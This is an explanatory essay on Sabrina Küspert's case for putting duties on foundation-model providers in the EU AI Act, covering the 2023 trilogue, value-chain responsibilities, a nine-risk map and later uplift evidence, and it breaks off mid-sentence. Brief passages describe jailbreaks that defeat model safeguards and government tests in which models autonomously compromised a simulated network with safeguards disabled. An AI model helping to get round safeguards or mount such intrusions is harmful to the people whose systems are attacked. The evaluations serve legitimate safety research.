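# Sabrina Küspert's case for regulating foundation models in the EU AI Act

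## What was being negotiated in 2023, and what was Küspert's role?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member states, then worked out their own positions, and the three institutions negotiated a common text in the second half of 2023. Much of the negotiation concerned models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which have many uses and can be built into other companies' products. The institutions had to decide whether the law should bind the companies that make such models or only the companies that apply them.

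Sabrina Küspert first worked on that question as a fellow at a Berlin think tank, where she co-wrote an essay on how these models reach the market (February 2023) and a policy brief on their risks (July 2023). She then joined the Commission's negotiating team for the Act and later the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models.

### A law organised by purpose

The Commission drafted the Act as product-safety law. Under EU rules for toys or medical devices, a manufacturer states what the product is for, meets the safety requirements for that kind of product and shows that it has met them before selling it. The 2021 draft applied the same method to AI systems. Nearly all of its rules depended on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider has in mind and describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

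The AI Act sorts systems into four tiers by their purpose. Wahal (2025) illustrates the tiers of the final Act in slides on the AI Office, but the 2021 draft already had them. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk uses, such as AI in employment or medical devices. A chatbot that people could mistake for a human must come with a disclosure, while spam filters and AI in video games face no rules. Most of the duties apply to the high-risk tier, where providers must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and reach adequate levels of accuracy and cybersecurity.

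The law can therefore treat two nearly identical programs very differently. One that sorts spam from other e-mail falls under no rules, while one that sorts job applications is high-risk. The method works well enough for software that one company builds for one purpose, because the company knows the purpose and the regulator knows whom to hold accountable. Engler and Renda (2022), writing for the think tank CEPS, described this as a linear view of the value chain, in which one entity places a system on the market and is responsible for it. They thought real supply chains took many more forms, and described seven.

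### Models without a single purpose

A general-purpose AI model is one that its developer has designed to produce many kinds of output, so that it can serve many applications. *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023) uses GPT-4 as its example. ChatGPT is a system that runs on GPT-4, as are a language-learning app and a visual aid for blind people, both made by other companies. OpenAI is the model provider, the company that develops the model and makes it available. The firm behind the language app is a downstream developer, which builds an application on someone else's model. The Act also calls this second firm a "provider", but of the AI system it sells.

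"Foundation model" means much the same as "general-purpose AI model". Maham and Küspert explain that the first term emphasises the model's role as a base for other systems, that the second emphasises the generality of its output, and that neither has precise boundaries. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) calls the definitions "similar and sometimes overlapping". In 2023, the choice of term mostly depended on who was writing. The Parliament used "foundation model", while Küspert's texts used "general-purpose AI model", as does the final Act.

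Such a model does not fit a law organised by purpose. Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023) explain in *The value chain of general-purpose AI* that EU product legislation assumes every product has an intended purpose, while the purposes of these models are by definition underdetermined. They cite OpenAI's figures for GPT-3, an earlier model, which was then used in more than 600 applications with over 100 intended purposes between them. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, compares the models to "digital plasticine" in a set of slides titled *The AI Act*.

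Under the 2021 draft, a provider's duties depend first on what its system is for. OpenAI could say that GPT-3 generates text, which is not on any list of high-risk uses, and so it would have no duties. If a start-up then built a tool for screening job applicants on top of GPT-3, that tool would have a high-risk purpose. The start-up would become its provider and take on the whole set of duties, including those that concern training data OpenAI collected.

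Classifying the model itself as high-risk would not have solved this, because almost any capable text model could be put to a high-risk use. The tiers would no longer separate models by risk, and a model in a video game would carry the same obligations as one in a hospital. The remaining options were to leave the model out of the law or to write duties for it that do not depend on its purpose.

Zenner's slides include an example of a long chain between model and citizen, in which a job seeker deals with a system that has OpenAI, Oracle, SAP and Hamburg behind it. According to Zenner, the Commission originally focused on the end of such a chain closest to the citizen, where the downstream provider and the "deployer", the organisation that uses the finished system, are found. Zenner openly prefers the final Act's shared responsibilities, so the slides are a participant's assessment of the draft.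 Their description of it, however, matches what Engler and Renda wrote while it was still being negotiated.

### Three positions by June 2023

The 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose AI. According to Küspert and her co-authors, the term first appeared in an amendment later that year. More proposals followed. In *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales*, a statement for a German parliamentary hearing in May 2023, Muller (2023) described proposals ranging from excluding general-purpose AI from the Act to giving it a separate status.

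The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It wanted some of the high-risk requirements to cover general-purpose AI systems that could end up in high-risk uses, with the Commission specifying how they would apply in a later implementing act. Maham and Küspert count the Council among the supporters of direct rules for these models. The Council did support such rules in principle, but companies could not have learned from its text exactly what they would have to do.

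ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. In response, the members of the European Parliament in charge of the Act acknowledged in the spring of 2023 that technical progress was "faster and more unpredictable than policymakers around the world have anticipated". The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. BMT noted in a German-language commentary on the draft that the position kept general-purpose AI as a category and added a new one, the foundation model. It defined a foundation model as a model trained on broad data, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks.

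Article 28b of the Parliament's text listed what the provider of a foundation model would have to do before releasing it:

- identify and reduce the risks it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and basic rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law, and document those that remained;
- use only datasets under suitable data governance, which included checking the sources and looking for bias;
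- reach "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity", and test for them, for instance with independent experts;
- keep down the use of energy and other resources;
- write the technical documentation and instructions that downstream developers need in order to meet their own duties;
- set up a quality management system, and register the model in an EU database.

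Providers of generative AI would have had additional duties, which Helberger sums up in a written statement for the German parliament as transparency, lawfulness of the output and openness about copyrighted training data. They would have had to make sure that people knew they were dealing with an AI, build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted works in the training data.

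These duties applied to the model itself, regardless of its intended purpose or later use. They covered models offered through an interface and models that anyone could download equally. The article also did not distinguish by size, so a small laboratory with a modest model would have faced the same duties as OpenAI.

The wording was also soft in some important places. Nobody would have needed a licence or an outside inspector's approval to release a model, and much depended on how the word "appropriate" was interpreted. For example, models needed an appropriate level of interpretability, meaning how well people can understand how a model arrives at its output. But Maham and Küspert write in the same policy brief that even developers do not yet understand the internal mechanisms of these models. It is hard to say what level would have been appropriate in 2023, or how a supervisor could have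 shown that a company had missed it. Standards and guidance would have had to specify both. The Parliament also wanted an AI Office that would monitor foundation models and report on them every year.

### How the trilogue worked

The Parliament and the Council both have to adopt an EU law in identical wording. The treaties give them up to three readings, which can take years, so they usually try to agree in the first. They seek that agreement through informal talks with the Commission, called the trilogue. *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2026), a note by the secretariat of the Council of the EU on a later amendment to the AI Act, describes this method.

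Trilogues take place behind closed doors. The Parliament sends the members who steered the law through committee, in this case Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache. The country holding the Council's rotating presidency, Spain in the second half of 2023, speaks for the governments. The Commission, which wrote the original draft, also attends to explain it and suggest compromises. The negotiators work from a table with the three institutions' versions side by side and a fourth column for the agreed text. Officials settle the easier articles in technical meetings and leave the contested ones to the politicians. The result is provisional until the Parliament and the Council have each voted for it.

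The governments had fixed the Council's position half a year before the Parliament adopted Article 28b, so Spain, negotiating for the Council, entered the talks without an agreed position on the article. Time was also short, as the trilogue was supposed to finish by 6 December, ahead of the 2024 European elections, according to *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023), a critical commentary from that December. On 10 November the talks stalled over resistance from Germany, France and Italy, which soon proposed self-regulation for foundation models instead.

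### Küspert's path, and two missing dates

Küspert started out as a strategy consultant at the Boston Consulting Group, where she helped set up the firm's global practice for responsible AI and advised companies and public bodies on new technologies. She then became a fellow at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a non-profit think tank in Berlin, now called interface, that works on technology and society. During the same period she had a research stay at the University of Oxford, where she worked on trustworthy AI, according to *Sabrina Küspert*, a short profile from the Bennett School at Cambridge. Her published biographies give no years for the consulting job and no starting date for the fellowship.

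The essay with Moës and Dunlop came out on 10 February 2023. The think tank published the policy brief on 20 July, and its author note describes Küspert, in the present tense, as a fellow there. The Stiftung Mercator's *Sabrina Küspert* dates her next position, a Mercator Fellowship on International Affairs, from September 2023 to August 2024. Her project was on global governance for trustworthy AI. The fellowship, in German the Mercator Kolleg, is for young people heading into international work. According to the Stiftung Mercator's *Sabine Sparwasser becomes new dean of the Mercator Fellowship for International Affairs*, the foundation runs it jointly with the German Academic Scholarship Foundation and in cooperation with the Federal Foreign Office.

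CPDP's *Over-enforcement or Under-protection*, a conference programme with the fullest version of Küspert's biography, says that she was a "Seconded Policy Expert" on the team that negotiated the AI Act for the Commission. It does not say which employer lent her or when. She cannot have joined the AI Office, her last move, before 21 February 2024, the founding date given in the encyclopedia article *European Artificial Intelligence Office*. The conference programme lists her as a policy officer there for a panel on Friday 23 May, a date that fits 2025. Her job was to help set up the governance system for general-purpose AI. According to the European Commission, the office's tasks include evaluating general-purpose AI models and drafting codes of practice for their providers.

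None of these biographies says when she left the think tank or when she started at the Commission. She probably left the think tank between 20 July and September 2023, because the Mercator profile already lists it under "previously", although the profile is undated and may date from after the fellowship began. The conference programme places her time in Berlin before the secondment, and the negotiators reached their political agreement in December 2023, so if she took part in the main bargaining, she must have started at the Commission in late summer or autumn that year. The secondment may have been part of the Mercator year, since the two seem to overlap, but no biography connects them.

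The gap matters little for the two 2023 texts, which both count as outside commentary. Küspert was a think-tank fellow when the policy brief appeared, and the essay, published five months earlier, carried a note that its views were the authors' own. The gap matters more for November 2023, when the three governments circulated their paper on self-regulation. She held the Mercator fellowship then and may already have been working for one of the negotiating parties.

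## Why did she argue that downstream companies could not carry the duties alone?

In the value-chain essay, Küspert and colleagues want the law to give each duty to the company best equipped to fulfil it. The choice of company depends largely on how the provider releases its model, and in early 2023 most providers did so in one of two ways.

### API access and open-source release

When a provider offers a model through an application programming interface (API), the model stays on the provider's servers, and the downstream developer sends it text or images and gets the output back. OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 and the image generator DALL-E this way. With an open-source release, the provider publishes all or part of a model under a licence that lets anyone download, change and share it. Stability AI and RunwayML did this with Stable Diffusion, an image generator very similar to DALL-E. A downstream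 developer can therefore have quite different access to two models that do nearly the same job.

| | API access | Open-source release |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the model | The provider | Anyone who downloads a copy |
| Who supplies computing power | Usually the provider, as part of the service | The downstream developer |
| How the provider earns money | Mostly subscriptions or a charge per use | Mostly indirectly, through hosting, support or a paid advanced version |
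| Who can test and retrain the model | The provider, and the downstream developer as far as the interface allows | The downstream developer, who can examine and change the model's parameters |
| Who can stop misuse | The provider, which can log use and cut off access | Nobody centrally, because the provider loses control of the copies |

The real market was more complicated than this. Some API providers returned only the model's output, while others let customers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. A company also gains little from permission to change an open model if it cannot afford the computing power to run it. And the two routes overlapped, since developers often imitated models available only through an API and then published the imitations.

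Küspert and colleagues do not say whether it is better to offer models through an API or release them openly. An API provider can build in safeguards, but this leaves control with the most powerful companies in the chain. Open release lets many more people study and improve a model. By February 2023, however, open models without safeguards had produced sexist and racist output, and there were lawsuits over copyrighted images. Some laboratories kept their models private, perhaps because of this trade-off. For its model MuZero, DeepMind published only research documents and partial code that does not run.

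### An illustration: screening job applicants

The hypothetical start-up from the earlier example, which builds a CV-screening tool on another company's language model, has to manage the risk that its tool discriminates, among other duties. This example does not come from the essay.

The start-up can test for bias without seeing inside the model by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in a name suggesting the applicant's race, then comparing the results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes an audit of this type, with fourteen models and 24,024 paired postings for each. The direction of the racial bias reversed between model generations. A result for one generation may not hold for the next, so an API customer would have to repeat the test whenever the provider changed the model.

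Correcting the bias is harder. Through an API, the start-up can remove names from the CVs, tell the model to ignore race, fine-tune it if the provider permits, or change supplier. Simple instructions can work well in controlled tests, according to *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), but job descriptions and candidate information vary widely in real hiring. The researchers therefore altered how the models represent race and gender internally, which left all four with minimal bias in a realistic test. A start-up that has downloaded its model could try this if it has the skill and hardware, but an API customer would need the provider to give it access to the model's internals.

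A capable company can fix many problems in an open model, but it cannot find out by itself what data the provider collected or filtered out, or which tests the provider ran before release. When a model is offered through an API, only the provider can see how all its customers use the model and correct a fault for all of them at once. The provider of an open model can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make downstream companies install it.

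Moving every duty to the provider would have created the same problem in reverse, because the provider does not know which jobs the start-up's clients are filling, what score an applicant needs, or whether a recruiter reads the rejected CVs.

### The same requirements for every release

Küspert and colleagues give three reasons why the draft Act fitted foundation models badly. First, the draft assumed a tangible product. An AI application instead involves many companies with very unequal control, and its underlying model can show new abilities during its life. Second, the models lack the single intended purpose the draft relied on. Third, the provider's choice between API and open source changes how risks reach users, which makes a uniform regime hard to apply.

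They then set out five challenges for legislators:

- how to define general-purpose AI when generality comes in degrees;
- how to take account of the different motives behind open-source releases;
- which regulatory tools will still work as business models change;
- how regulators can gain the expertise to oversee models that affect society as a whole;
- how to involve the people affected by AI, including those whom policymakers usually leave out.

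The essay's main recommendation, which concerns regulatory tools, is that requirements for design, quality and reliability should be the same however a provider releases its model, so that the law does not distort the market. Otherwise, a provider could avoid stricter rules for API access by publishing its model, or stricter rules for open release by keeping the model behind an API. The essay names seven more business practices besides these two, including models trained for a single client, resale through consulting firms, and online marketplaces. Providers could still prove compliance in different ways. For example, a provider with an API might show a regulator its usage logs, which an open-source provider does not have.

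Engler and Renda had seen the same problem in 2022 but proposed nearly the opposite solution. They wanted the Act to discourage API access for high-risk systems, because companies would otherwise sell systems they could not fully observe, let alone control. For model providers they suggested only "soft commitments". Their proposal would have given the CV start-up a strong reason to choose a model it could download and inspect. But the start-up would then have needed its own computing power and given up models available only through an API. Küspert and her co-authors would have let it use either kind of model.

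Their essay mostly raises questions, however, and drafts no legal duties. It does not specify how reliable a model must be, which tests the provider should run or who is liable when a downstream product fails. It also does not explicitly argue that downstream companies cannot carry the duties alone. A reader can infer this from its account of who controls what, but Küspert's second text states it much more directly.

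### Inherited flaws

Maham and Küspert argue in the risk brief that an application inherits core structural elements of the model it is built on, along with the risks from that model's design and development. They add that these dependencies often remain after fine-tuning and prevent downstream developers from managing the resulting risks effectively. For this last claim, the brief relies on Kak and West's paper for the AI Now Institute. The hiring research, published two years after the brief, suggests that the claim is too strong for open models. The claim holds up better for models behind an API.

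Scale makes the problem worse, since a shortcoming in one model could affect thousands of applications. Maham and Küspert cite an online market map that listed about 300 applications built on general-purpose models in January 2023 and over 800 in July. Given this growth, they thought it plausible that the true total had already passed a thousand.

These figures don't show how many applications shared a flaw or caused harm because of it. The 800 products did not all run on the same model, and a biased model matters less in a game than in a hiring tool. But the count does support the argument that fixing a flaw in the model itself takes less work overall, because one provider can correct it once, while hundreds of companies would each have to find it and work around it.

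Downstream companies also had little bargaining power. A few developers controlled access to their models and support for them, and many small and medium-sized firms complained that lack of access held them back. A start-up in that position can ask for details of the training data but can hardly insist on them, which is a good reason to require developers by law to provide them.

### The case for regulating applications

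The law professor Philipp Hacker and his co-authors Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer published a paper on large generative models on 5 February 2023, five days before the essay came out. In that early version, they argued that lawmakers should regulate specific high-risk uses rather than the underlying model, with an exception for non-discrimination rules, which might apply to the model's developer.

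A later version of the paper soon went further, proposing minimum standards for all large generative models. Hacker (2023) quotes it in *Expert Testimony on Generative AI*, written for a German parliamentary hearing that May. The standards included transparency, selected duties on training data, cybersecurity, sustainability and content moderation, on top of existing law such as data protection. The full high-risk rules would apply only where someone used a model for a high-risk purpose. Companies along the value chain would also have to cooperate, and each would get the information it needed to comply.

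In both versions, risk management belongs to the application. Hacker and his co-authors compare models to screws, which have to meet strict aerospace standards if they are for a spaceship but not if they are from a DIY store. Hacker therefore objected to the Parliament's draft of Article 28b, which would have made every foundation-model provider assess and reduce foreseeable risks. In his view, this amounted to treating all such models as high-risk. He thought providers would spend money on hypothetical risks, and smaller developers might drop out, leaving the market to a few large companies.

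The comparison is only partly convincing. A spaceship builder can order a better screw and measure it on arrival, but the CV start-up gets the same model as the games company and cannot inspect its internals if it uses an API. The later version of the paper partly allows for this by placing some data and security duties on the developer, because they are too important to leave to individual deployers.

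By May 2023, the two sides were closer than the February abstract suggests. Both wanted some duties for model providers, and both thought that downstream companies depended on information from upstream. They still disagreed about whether a provider should have to look for risks before anyone has decided what to use the model for. The value-chain essay leaves this open, because its "design, quality and reliability requirements" could include a broad risk assessment or only checks on data and security.

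### Volunteers and companies

If every form of release faced equal requirements, a group of volunteers that publishes a model would have the same duties as OpenAI, without its lawyers or revenue. Engler and Renda wanted the Act to explicitly exempt anyone who puts an AI system online as free and open-source software.

Küspert and colleagues partly answer this objection. They ask legislators to distinguish "grassroot developers volunteering their talent" from companies that release open models as a business strategy, and to consult the volunteer communities about where to draw the line. This is consistent with their main recommendation, because the distinction depends on who the developer is rather than on the release channel. But they do not say which duties volunteers would escape, and a start-up that builds on a volunteer's model also needs to know what is in it, however little money the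 volunteer has.

### Where the division of duties stands

The final Act gives duties to both model providers and the companies that build AI systems on their models. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for a think tank project that Amazon and Microsoft supported, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) recall that companies building AI systems had argued that they could not answer for risks in the model, while model providers had replied that the risks became real only in a specific system.

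For the CV start-up, the result resembles what Küspert and her co-authors asked for. Most model providers must give it documentation on what the model can and cannot do, and its supplier must agree in writing what information and technical access to provide. The start-up does not normally have to document the model's training data itself, as *Governance-as-Code* (2026) explains, and can largely rely on what the provider supplies. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) adds that providers should state clearly whether and under what conditions their model suits high-risk uses.

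Recent scholarship also mostly favours shared duties. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, assigns safety and transparency to those who train a model, and risk management and oversight to those who adapt or deploy it, based on what each can control and foresee. Companies that modify a model can make it more dangerous, for instance by weakening its safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) argues that the number and variety of these companies would make direct regulation difficult, and that rules on upstream developers will probably be necessary.

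It is less clear when a company that modifies a model becomes a model provider itself. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used in the original training, which a start-up fine-tuning a large model would rarely reach. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) raises a more basic problem, that the boundary between a model and the system around it remains uncertain.

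The Act also differs from the essay in how it treats open-source release. Providers of open-source models do not have to supply the downstream documentation unless their model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The exemption depends on the licence and the model, so companies can qualify as well as volunteers. Meyers and colleagues also note that the Act barely considers platforms that host other companies' models, although Microsoft's catalogue alone had more than 1,700. They call for "value-chain neutrality", meaning the law should not favour one arrangement of companies over another without good reason. This extends the essay's recommendation from the release of a model to the whole value chain.

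The most important gap for the inherited-flaws argument is in incident reporting. According to Meyers and colleagues, a model provider that learns of a serious incident has no specific duty under the Act to warn the other companies that build on the same model. Those companies don't have to report incidents to the model provider either. If the CV start-up discovered a dangerous fault in the model it uses, hundreds of other products could keep running with the same fault.

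## Which risks did she think called for rules on the models themselves?

In July 2023, Küspert and Pegah Maham made a case that went beyond the flaws applications inherit from a model. Their policy brief maps nine risks in three categories, for the politicians and officials who were about to finish the AI Act. It doesn't show which of them wrote which part, so the map has to be attributed to both.

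### The nine risks

| Category | Cause | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Nobody can fully predict or control how the models behave | Discrimination and stereotypes; misinformation and privacy violations; accidents |
| Misuse | The same abilities serve harmful and beneficial ends | Cyber crime; biosecurity threats; politically motivated misuse |
| Systemic risks | A few companies develop the models, and society adopts them very fast | Concentrated economic power and inequality; uniform values; change too fast for society to adapt |

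These models are unreliable because developers train a neural network on large amounts of data instead of writing out its rules, so even the developers cannot fully explain its behaviour. Testing only helps up to a point, because nobody can try every possible input, and good behaviour on some inputs does not guarantee it on similar ones. As an example of stereotyping, Maham and Küspert cite an experiment in which only 7% of the pictures of doctors made by the image generator Stable Diffusion seemed to show women, although women make up 39% of doctors in the United States. Their examples of serious accidents are mostly hypothetical, such as a factory robot that fails to recognise a worker. They acknowledge this and explain that nobody had yet used such models in critical large-scale systems.

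Foundation models can be misused because a model that writes a convincing e-mail for a bank can write an equally convincing one for someone impersonating the bank. One of the brief's examples is a Russian "troll factory" that spent more than a million dollars a month and targeted the 2016 US presidential election. If a model can write the posts, many more groups can afford such a campaign.

The systemic risks come from the small number of developers and the speed of adoption. When a few models reach hundreds of millions of people, so do the values their developers train into them. Maham asked ChatGPT why rent caps are bad and got a list of reasons against them. When she asked why they are good, it gave arguments for both sides. One exchange is weak evidence, but the brief also cites a study in which ChatGPT's answers to a German voting-advice questionnaire consistently came closest to the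 Green party's. Both examples concern early versions of ChatGPT, so they are limited evidence about the models of 2026.

### Why a reliable model would not be enough

According to Maham and Küspert, misuse and systemic risks would remain "even if a model is entirely trustworthy and reliable". A fraudster can also use a model that reliably does what its user wants. Reliability might make some systemic risks worse, since employers have more reason to replace staff with a model that makes no mistakes.

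The argument works better for systemic risks than for misuse. Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, but users get around this with "jailbreaks", prompts written to defeat the safeguards. A jailbreak leads to misuse, but it is also a failure of reliability, because the model does something its provider tried to prevent. The paper concedes this connection in a footnote. A perfectly reliable model would refuse everything its provider had ruled out, but it would still help with harmful requests that look like ordinary work, such as drafting political messages for a fake campaign. Some providers would not build in safeguards at all.

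Maham and Küspert say that the categories overlap, and they call the map a starting point. The distinction still matters for legislators, because a law that only required models to be accurate and robust would do little about most of the six risks outside the first category.

### From risks to rules

Legislators could respond to these risks by regulating model providers, regulating users, or waiting. Maham and Küspert's first reason for regulating providers is that they "might be the only ones capable of effectively mitigating" the risks, because only providers have the necessary information, access and expertise. Maham and Küspert did not expect providers to do enough voluntarily.

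Maham and Küspert's second reason is that progress kept surprising experts. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted that AI would reach 13% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by mid-2022, but it reached 50%. The brief also cites a history of AI from early 2021, in which an Oxford professor of computer science described writing interesting stories as "nowhere near solved". About two years later, models could do it. In all of the brief's examples, experts expected too little progress, so the examples don't show how often experts expect too much. They still support the brief's warning against "overfitting to the concerns of today", since a fixed list of dangerous uses may be out of date before the law applies.

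They also argue that risk grows as models become more capable and more people use them. They write that capabilities "and thus risks" scale with the size of a model in the "current technological paradigm", and that larger models need more computing power to train. In a footnote, they add that data, model design and better algorithms also matter, and that experts did not agree on whether the relationship between size and capability would continue.

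The brief doesn't give enough support for its claim that more capable models pose greater risks. The claim is plausible for cyber crime, since a more capable model can help criminals do more damage. It is much less clear for discrimination, since a mediocre model that screens applicants for thousands of employers could do more harm than a brilliant one that few people use. Computing power is therefore a better guide to some of the nine risks than to others, which matters because the final Act uses it as a threshold.

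### What a duty on providers could reach

In their brief, Maham and Küspert called for a strong AI Act with direct rules for the providers of general-purpose AI models. They mostly quoted the Parliament's proposals for those rules, such as risk reduction and independent testing, instead of drafting their own. They also said that the Act would not be enough, and that further measures could include education programmes for decision-makers and the public, redistributive policies, industrial policy for trustworthy AI, funding for research on AI ethics and safety, and international agreements. They saw an opportunity for such measures in the European Commission's 2024–2029 term.

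They do not say which measure would address which risk, although the risks on the map call for very different measures. Privacy is one of the clearest cases for a duty on providers. Models can memorise phone numbers and medical documents, and according to the brief, nobody can simply remove such data after training. The provider has to filter it out beforehand, and no downstream company can do this for it. Providers can also test for bias and false statements before release. They can only partly prevent accidents, because the manufacturer of the factory robot decides whether it has a second sensor or an emergency stop.

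A provider can make cybercrime and biological misuse harder by training the model to refuse harmful requests, watching for suspicious use and protecting the model from theft. Political misuse is harder to prevent because propaganda can look like ordinary campaign writing, and a government that wants to monitor its citizens can run an openly released model on its own computers.

Rules on the models themselves would mostly not address the systemic risks. The brief complains that society cannot debate a model's values because they are hidden. Requiring developers to publish the guidelines behind those values would address this complaint, but it would not make the values more diverse. Letting users choose their own version of a model could help with diversity, but the brief warns that it would create echo chambers. Rules on access and documentation might slightly improve small companies' position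 against the large developers, but they would not redistribute income.

Disruption of the labour market is the hardest risk to address through rules on models. If a model works as intended and a company dismisses half its translators, the provider has not broken any sensible safety rule. Retraining, unemployment insurance, and changes to schools and examinations are tasks for governments. The claim that only developers can mitigate the risks therefore holds for much of the first category and parts of the second, but hardly at all for the third. Maham and Küspert imply this by listing redistribution and education as additional measures, which would be unnecessary if rules for providers were enough.

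### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The final Act uses the term "systemic risk" differently from the brief, where a risk is systemic because of how the industry develops the technology and how society adopts it. In the Act, the term refers to risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, states that such risks "result from particularly high capabilities" (as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

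The legal category therefore includes much that Maham and Küspert placed in other categories. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 110* lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Most of these belong under unreliability or misuse in the brief. The recital also mentions negative effects on democratic processes and economic security, which come closer to the brief's third category.

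If a model well behind the best ones marked essays in most European schools, Maham and Küspert would have reason to worry about uniform values and about schools having no time to adapt. The model's capabilities would not put it in the Act's special category, although Recital 111 also allows for models whose reach gives them a significant impact on the EU market. A highly capable model with few users could fall into the category straight away.

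Scholars do not use the term "systemic risk" consistently either. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) collects its meanings from academic papers, and these extend to AI acting against human interests, which the brief treats as an accident risk. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the Act has turned systemic risk into a "flexible yet uncertain legal category" rather than removing this uncertainty.

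The brief uses "systemic risks" in a sense closer to that of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which also has three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critical response to the report, summarises its systemic risks as those of "widespread deployment", including effects on the labour market, market concentration and a global divide in AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) keeps the three categories.

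The 2025 report counts privacy as a systemic risk, while the brief puts it under unreliability. The report also lists environmental damage, which is not among the brief's nine risks, and treats copyright as a separate risk, while the brief mentions it only in passing under disruption of work. The similarity between the two classifications does not show that the report's experts drew on the brief, because dividing harm by how people use a technology, how it fails and how its spread affects society is a fairly obvious way to organise the subject.

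### Biological risk: weaker evidence than the brief suggested

Maham and Küspert feared that models could help laypeople develop biological weapons. One of their examples was an AI model that proposed new toxic molecules within hours. But researchers had built that model for drug discovery, so rules for general-purpose models would not have covered it. Their brief included no evidence from laypeople working in a laboratory.

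*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. About half the participants could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

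That result doesn't suggest a large effect, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one. So few people succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI also tended to get further through the individual procedures. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and the models have improved since.

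AI helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Models could evidently give novices better answers, but in mid-2025 this had not yet made many of them competent in a laboratory.

The trial also complicates the argument from surprise, because this time subject experts and experienced forecasters overestimated how many novices would complete the core tasks. They had predicted that 27% of those with AI would do so, and 12% of those without.

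### Cyber crime: stronger evidence than the brief had

The brief was more cautious about cyber crime. It predicted that models would make fraud and phishing more convincing, but described their likely contribution to attacks on computer systems as unclear, partly because criminals could already get malicious software cheaply.

By December 2026, there was much stronger evidence of the models' abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and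 $168.

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers had planned. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the earlier Astra model, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems if used offensively, but that it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. These tests measure capability and not how much crime the models have caused.

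They do support what Maham and Küspert wrote about the pace of progress. A model had first completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April 2026. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said of the harder simulation, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Providers can also demonstrably reduce the risk of cyber crime. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also monitors accounts it considers high-risk and applies stricter limits to them, which the provider of a downloadable model cannot do.

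## How do her arguments bear on the self-regulation proposal, and what became law?

In the autumn of 2023, the Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council were making progress on rules for foundation models. The Parliament's Article 28b had given every provider the same duties, but the two sides were now discussing a tiered approach, with a stricter regime for "high-impact" models. According to Bareis, this approach would have involved, for example, testers trying to get around a model's safeguards before release (red-teaming) and outside auditors later checking the model for bias and security problems.

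The talks broke down on 10 November. France, supported by Germany and Italy, had led the opposition to any regulation of foundation models, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's commentary, attributes the resistance to pressure from domestic AI companies. Bareis names Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France. On 15 November Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, said the institutions could perhaps end the deadlock by leaving the models out of the text and letting a future AI body deal with them, though this was "not the desired scenario".

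### The three-country paper

On Saturday 18 November, the three governments circulated a joint paper. They wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI systems and their uses but not the foundation models underneath, because they saw the risks "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". For the models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct, in line with principles the G7 had recently agreed. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, a news agency's report from that month, and Euractiv describe the main elements:

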